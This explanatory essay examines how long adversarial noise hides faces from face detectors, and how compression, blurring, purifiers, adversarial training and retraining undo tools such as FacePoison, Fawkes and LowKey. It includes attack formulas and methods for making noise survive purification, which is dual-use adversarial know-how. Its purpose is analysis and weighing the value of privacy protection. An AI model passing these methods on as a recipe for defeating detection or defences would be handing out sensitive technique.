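JPEG, the usual format for shared photos, saves space mainly by discarding fine detail. The encoder divides a photo into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of an interval. The quality setting determines the intervals, which are generally wider for finer patterns.

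At quality 75, a widely used set of intervals for brightness runs from 5 to about 60. Noise with an ε of 8 typically changes the strength of each pattern by about 8 if the signs in neighbouring pixels are unrelated. If a broad pattern has a strength of 40 and an interval of 6, the encoder stores 42 without the noise and 48 with it, so most of the change survives. For a fine pattern with a strength of 5 and an interval of 50, the encoder stores 0 either way, and the noise disappears.

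Most encoders also store colour at half the photo's width and height. Each stored colour value averages four pixels, which roughly halves FGSM's coloured grain. Shrinking the whole photo to half its width likewise cuts the brightness noise from 8 steps to about 4.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. If the noise at each pixel is unrelated to the noise at the others, a 5 by 5 pixel blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel reduces it from 8 steps to about 2.3. A standard deviation of 2 pixels reduces it to about 1.7.

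Real adversarial noise survives better than these figures suggest, because some of its signs are related. If the gradient has the same sign across a whole patch of skin, the noise darkens or lightens the entire patch, and averaging barely weakens that change. Such broad patterns are more likely when a detector shrinks photos before scanning them, since neighbouring pixels then get similar gradients. The attack may also be stronger than necessary. If the noise lowers a face's score by 10 points when 4 would be enough, it can lose half its effect and still hide the face.

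### How much survived in tests

Bose and Aarabi compressed the photos that their trained generator had perturbed. At quality 75, the detector found 5% of the 600 faces, up from 0.5% before compression. At very low quality, it found most of them again. They cite a theory that real photos occupy a small part of the space of possible images, adversarial examples lie just outside that part, and compression moves them back in.

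Li, Yang and colleagues tried JPEG quality settings from 60 to 100, added random noise, and blurred the photos with a 5-by-5 window. Compression didn't affect detection in unaltered photos, but it weakened the attack. Noise made for the two detectors built on VGG16 held up better than noise made for the two built on ResNet. Random noise undid the attack only slowly, but a blur with a standard deviation above 2 almost eliminated its effect.

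FacePoison's noise was harder to remove. At JPEG quality 50, Zhu and colleagues still measured F1-scores of only around 10%. Shrinking the photos by random amounts, down to half size, made little difference, and the attack still worked after blurring with windows of 3 and 5 pixels.

The strength of the noise may explain part of the gap. Li, Yang and colleagues limited the mean squared error to 0.00005, which is an RMSE of about 1.8 steps if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1. FacePoison could change each value by up to 8 steps. A blur that removes four-fifths of the noise could leave FacePoison with almost as much as the earlier attack started with.

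Zhu and colleagues also imitated the processing that Facebook and Twitter apply to uploads. They did this offline because of the platforms' upload limits, so the photos never passed through either site. The table shows F1-scores in per cent, with the results for a purifier, a network that tries to remove the noise, in the last column:

| Detector | Original photos | With noise | Facebook-style processing | Twitter-style processing | Purifier |
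| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetinaFace | 94.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 54.5 |
| YOLO5Face | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 72.5 |
| PyramidBox | 98.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 86.2 |
| S3FD | 98.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 78.5 |
| DSFD | 98.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 81.7 |

The simulated uploads raised no score by more than 1.1 percentage points. But *Towards compression-resistant privacy-preserving photo sharing on social networks* (2020) describes adversarial photo protection in general as sensitive to the compression that social networks use.

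The FacePoison results come from noise made with full access to each detector. Someone uploading to a private service has to rely on noise made for another detector. That noise is often much less effective to begin with, so compression could be enough to make the face detectable again. These tests also used iterative attacks or a trained generator, so they don't show how well one-step FGSM noise survives.

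### Removing the noise on purpose

A purifier takes a perturbed photo and produces a cleaner version. To train one, a company can add adversarial noise to ordinary photos and adjust the network until its output resembles the originals. A typical loss is

L = ‖P(x + δ) − x‖² + λ · ‖f(P(x + δ)) − f(x)‖²

Here P is the purifier, δ is the noise, and f is a network that turns an image into features. The first part of the loss compares pixels. The second compares features, which matters because a small leftover pattern can still disrupt a detector. A service could run its detector on the purified copy and show users the photo they uploaded, so they wouldn't see any loss of image quality.

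The purifier that Zhu and colleagues tested restored much, but not all, of the detectors' performance. PyramidBox's F1-score after purification was 86.2%, which means it found at least 76% of the faces. RetinaFace's was 54.5%, which means it found at least 37%. Zhu and colleagues don't report scores for purified copies of unaltered photos, so the purifier itself may have caused some of the remaining loss.

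Other researchers rebuild the image in different ways. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) calls reconstruction with a diffusion model a promising defence for models that spot AI-generated faces.

#### How an attacker might adapt

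An attacker who has the purifier can treat it as the first part of the detector. Each step of an iterative attack then becomes

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(D(P(xₖ)), y)))

where D is the detector. Backpropagation runs through both networks, so the attack looks for noise that still works after cleaning. JPEG needs an extra trick because its rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attacker can ignore the rounding during the backward pass, or replace it with a smooth approximation.

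Zhu and colleagues didn't adapt FacePoison to the purifier, so an attacker who did might get better results. But a company has no reason to publish its purifier, so the attacker would have to use a substitute for it, as well as for the detector, and hope that the noise transfers to the real ones.

The company can remove the noise more easily if every photo from one user carries the same pattern. Averaging many photos blurs their contents together but preserves the shared pattern, so the company can estimate the noise and subtract it. In *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an effective countermeasure against their own shared-noise method, which had fooled face recognition models more than 85% of the time. FGSM is less vulnerable to averaging because it computes new noise for each photo.

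#### Flagging altered photos

A service could also train a classifier to flag perturbed photos, including those in which the detector finds no face. It could then send the flagged photos to a purifier or a second detector, or ask the user to tag them by hand.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes such classifiers for faces as effective only in very restricted tests with a small, fixed group of people. They do much better when the company has the tool that made the noise. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on clean and altered photos of 25 people and tested them on photos of 20 others. For both Fawkes and LowKey, the classifiers caught 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos they flagged were altered.

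An attacker can adapt to this defence too. *GraphRectify* (2026) tests its classifiers with attacks, including one-step FGSM, that use a loss designed both to fool the main model and to make the classifier label the altered image as clean.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool. For each batch of training photos, the developer computes noise against the current version of the model, adds it, and trains the model to give the right answers anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for this in 2014 and gave the clean and altered images equal weight:

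L_train = 0.5 · L(x, y) + 0.5 · L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

The noise has to be recomputed throughout training because the model's weak directions change as it learns.

Adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, with an ε of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. Training on random noise of similar size left it near 90%. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

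The error rate on ordinary digits even fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%, although Goodfellow and colleagues also made the network larger. Later results on photos are less favourable.

#### Why one-step examples are not enough

Training on FGSM examples teaches a model to resist the noise from a single large step, but it doesn't check the smaller changes along the way. The invented detector described earlier would pass a one-step test at ε = 8 because its score dips below zero but recovers before that point. An iterative attack could stop at ε = 5, where the score is lowest, and hide the face.

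Training can produce this kind of curve because bending the loss near each photo is one way to make FGSM's gradient misleading. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) warns that training on a single attack, such as FGSM, risks this and can leave a model weak against attacks it was not trained on. Suggested remedies include varying ε and mixing FGSM with iterative attacks. *StyleAT* (2026), a method for face recognition models, trains with short iterative attacks.

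Attacks with large steps can also make a defence look much better than it is. RobustDet, a defence for object detectors, includes a component meant to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. Its developers reported a score of 41.5 under attack. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked the released model with the same ε of 8 but reduced each step from 8 to 2, and the score fell to 0.7. They found that the component worked only against large changes, so several small ones could get past it.

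*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses the original figures, describing RobustDet as better than two adversarially trained rivals and as losing about 20 points under attack at best. Li, Chen and Hu's results suggest that RobustDet actually loses nearly all of its performance.

### What robustness costs

The most useful figures for face detectors come from general object detectors, which have a similar design. Li, Chen and Hu measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects without reporting false ones. They counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. These are results for Faster R-CNN and SSD, a single-stage detector, under a 20-step attack with an ε of 8:

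| Detector | Training | Ordinary photos | Attacked photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, from a robust base network | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| SSD | Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| SSD | RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 |

The best method started with a base network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. It halved the drop in score on ordinary photos to 10.7 points, but the attack still removed more than half of the remaining score. In a separate test with an ε of 4, small objects were especially hard to protect, which would matter for faces in the background of a group photo.

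Newer work on image classifiers shows a similar trade-off. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a related design. ImageNet models trained to resist an ε of 4 were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photos than their counterparts. They were right 73.1% of the time on ordinary photos and 46.7% under attack. For CIFAR-10 models trained to resist an ε of 8, the average drop in accuracy on ordinary photos was 7.6 points.

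Newer defenses may lose less accuracy on ordinary photos. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports a method for models that identify where a photo was taken. The method raised one model's accuracy under attack from zero to 47.3% while lowering its accuracy on ordinary photos by 4.6 points. Plain adversarial training achieved higher accuracy under attack only when it lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 14.3 points.

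A detector that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. In tests with visible patches, *AdROD* (2026) found that an adversarially trained detector did noticeably worse when the object and patch types differed from those in training.

A company doesn't have to lose 5 or 10 points of accuracy on everybody's photos to find the few people who add noise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined an accurate recognition model with a robust one, and ran the robust one only when the first was unsure. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean photos went through both models, and on those clean photos overall the combined system was at least as accurate as the first model alone. A tagging service could similarly run a robust detector only on photos where its main detector found no face, so the noise would have to fool both.

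### A posted photo cannot change

Once somebody posts a photo, its noise is fixed, but the company can replace its detector and scan the photo again. If each new detector had an independent 30% chance of finding the hidden face, five rescans would find it 83% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower because successive detectors are similar, but each rescan gives the company another chance to find the face.

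Radiya-Dixit and colleagues developed this argument for the reference-photo tools Fawkes and LowKey. They note that attackers have the advantage when they alter the photo a model analyses, because the company must choose its defence first. A user has this advantage when uploading a photo to a tagging service. But the service keeps the photo and the user can't update the noise in that copy, so the advantage then passes to the company.

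Their experiments suggest that protection can fade quickly. Noise they made using four of the best image classifiers of 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially affected only the recognition model it was built to attack. The April 2021 version worked on several models but failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

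Updating Fawkes didn't make up for photos already altered with the old version. The new version on its own had fooled one model every time, but that model was wrong only 6% of the time when half of a person's photos had noise from the old version and half from the new one.

The company can also train against a particular tool without waiting. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public face photos through Fawkes and LowKey and trained a recognition model on the clean and altered versions. Before this training, the model misidentified people who used the tools 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, its error rate for users of the tools was no higher than for the average person. This is easier than general adversarial training because the noise can't be adapted to the new model. Giving each user secret, random variations of the noise might help, but designing such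 an attack is an open problem, and it would still be vulnerable to better models.

These tests measured recognition and classification, not how long noise would hide a face from a detector. Retraining a detector may not be enough to defeat the noise, since Li, Yang and colleagues' noise still disrupted retrained detectors that kept the same base network. A new base network, or training on the noise itself, would be a much greater threat to the protection of old photos.

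Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher, told Vice that companies would modify their algorithms if Fawkes became widely used. A tool with few users may therefore keep working longer than a popular one, because companies have less reason to defeat it.

### Is brief protection worth having?

The equalAIs team knew its noise might stop working, but argued that even partial or brief protection would support public debate about consent. Daniel Pedraza, the project's manager, later told Vice that the team had not kept the tool up to date and that "the win was people talking about it".

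Better detectors don't refute this argument, because a demonstration that stops working after a year can still start a debate. But there is little evidence that equalAIs did. Pedraza thought more people were concerned about face recognition in 2020 than in 2018, but the news about Clearview AI's face database could explain that increase on its own.

Brief protection may be enough for a photo that its owner plans to delete next week, provided the service deletes its copy too. It is a poor reason to post a photo that would be harmful if someone identified the person in it ten years later.

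Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry most that false confidence in a tool will lead people to post photos they otherwise wouldn't, leaving them with less privacy than if the tool had never existed. Joey Bose told Dark Reading that the only way to guarantee privacy is to remove content from the picture, which makes it less useful.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition, and equalAIs also lists regulation among the options it wanted to explore. They disagree mainly about whether to offer the public a tool in the meantime. The risk of false confidence is a good reason not to promise lasting privacy, but a weaker reason not to offer a demonstration that clearly warns users that a later detector may find their faces.
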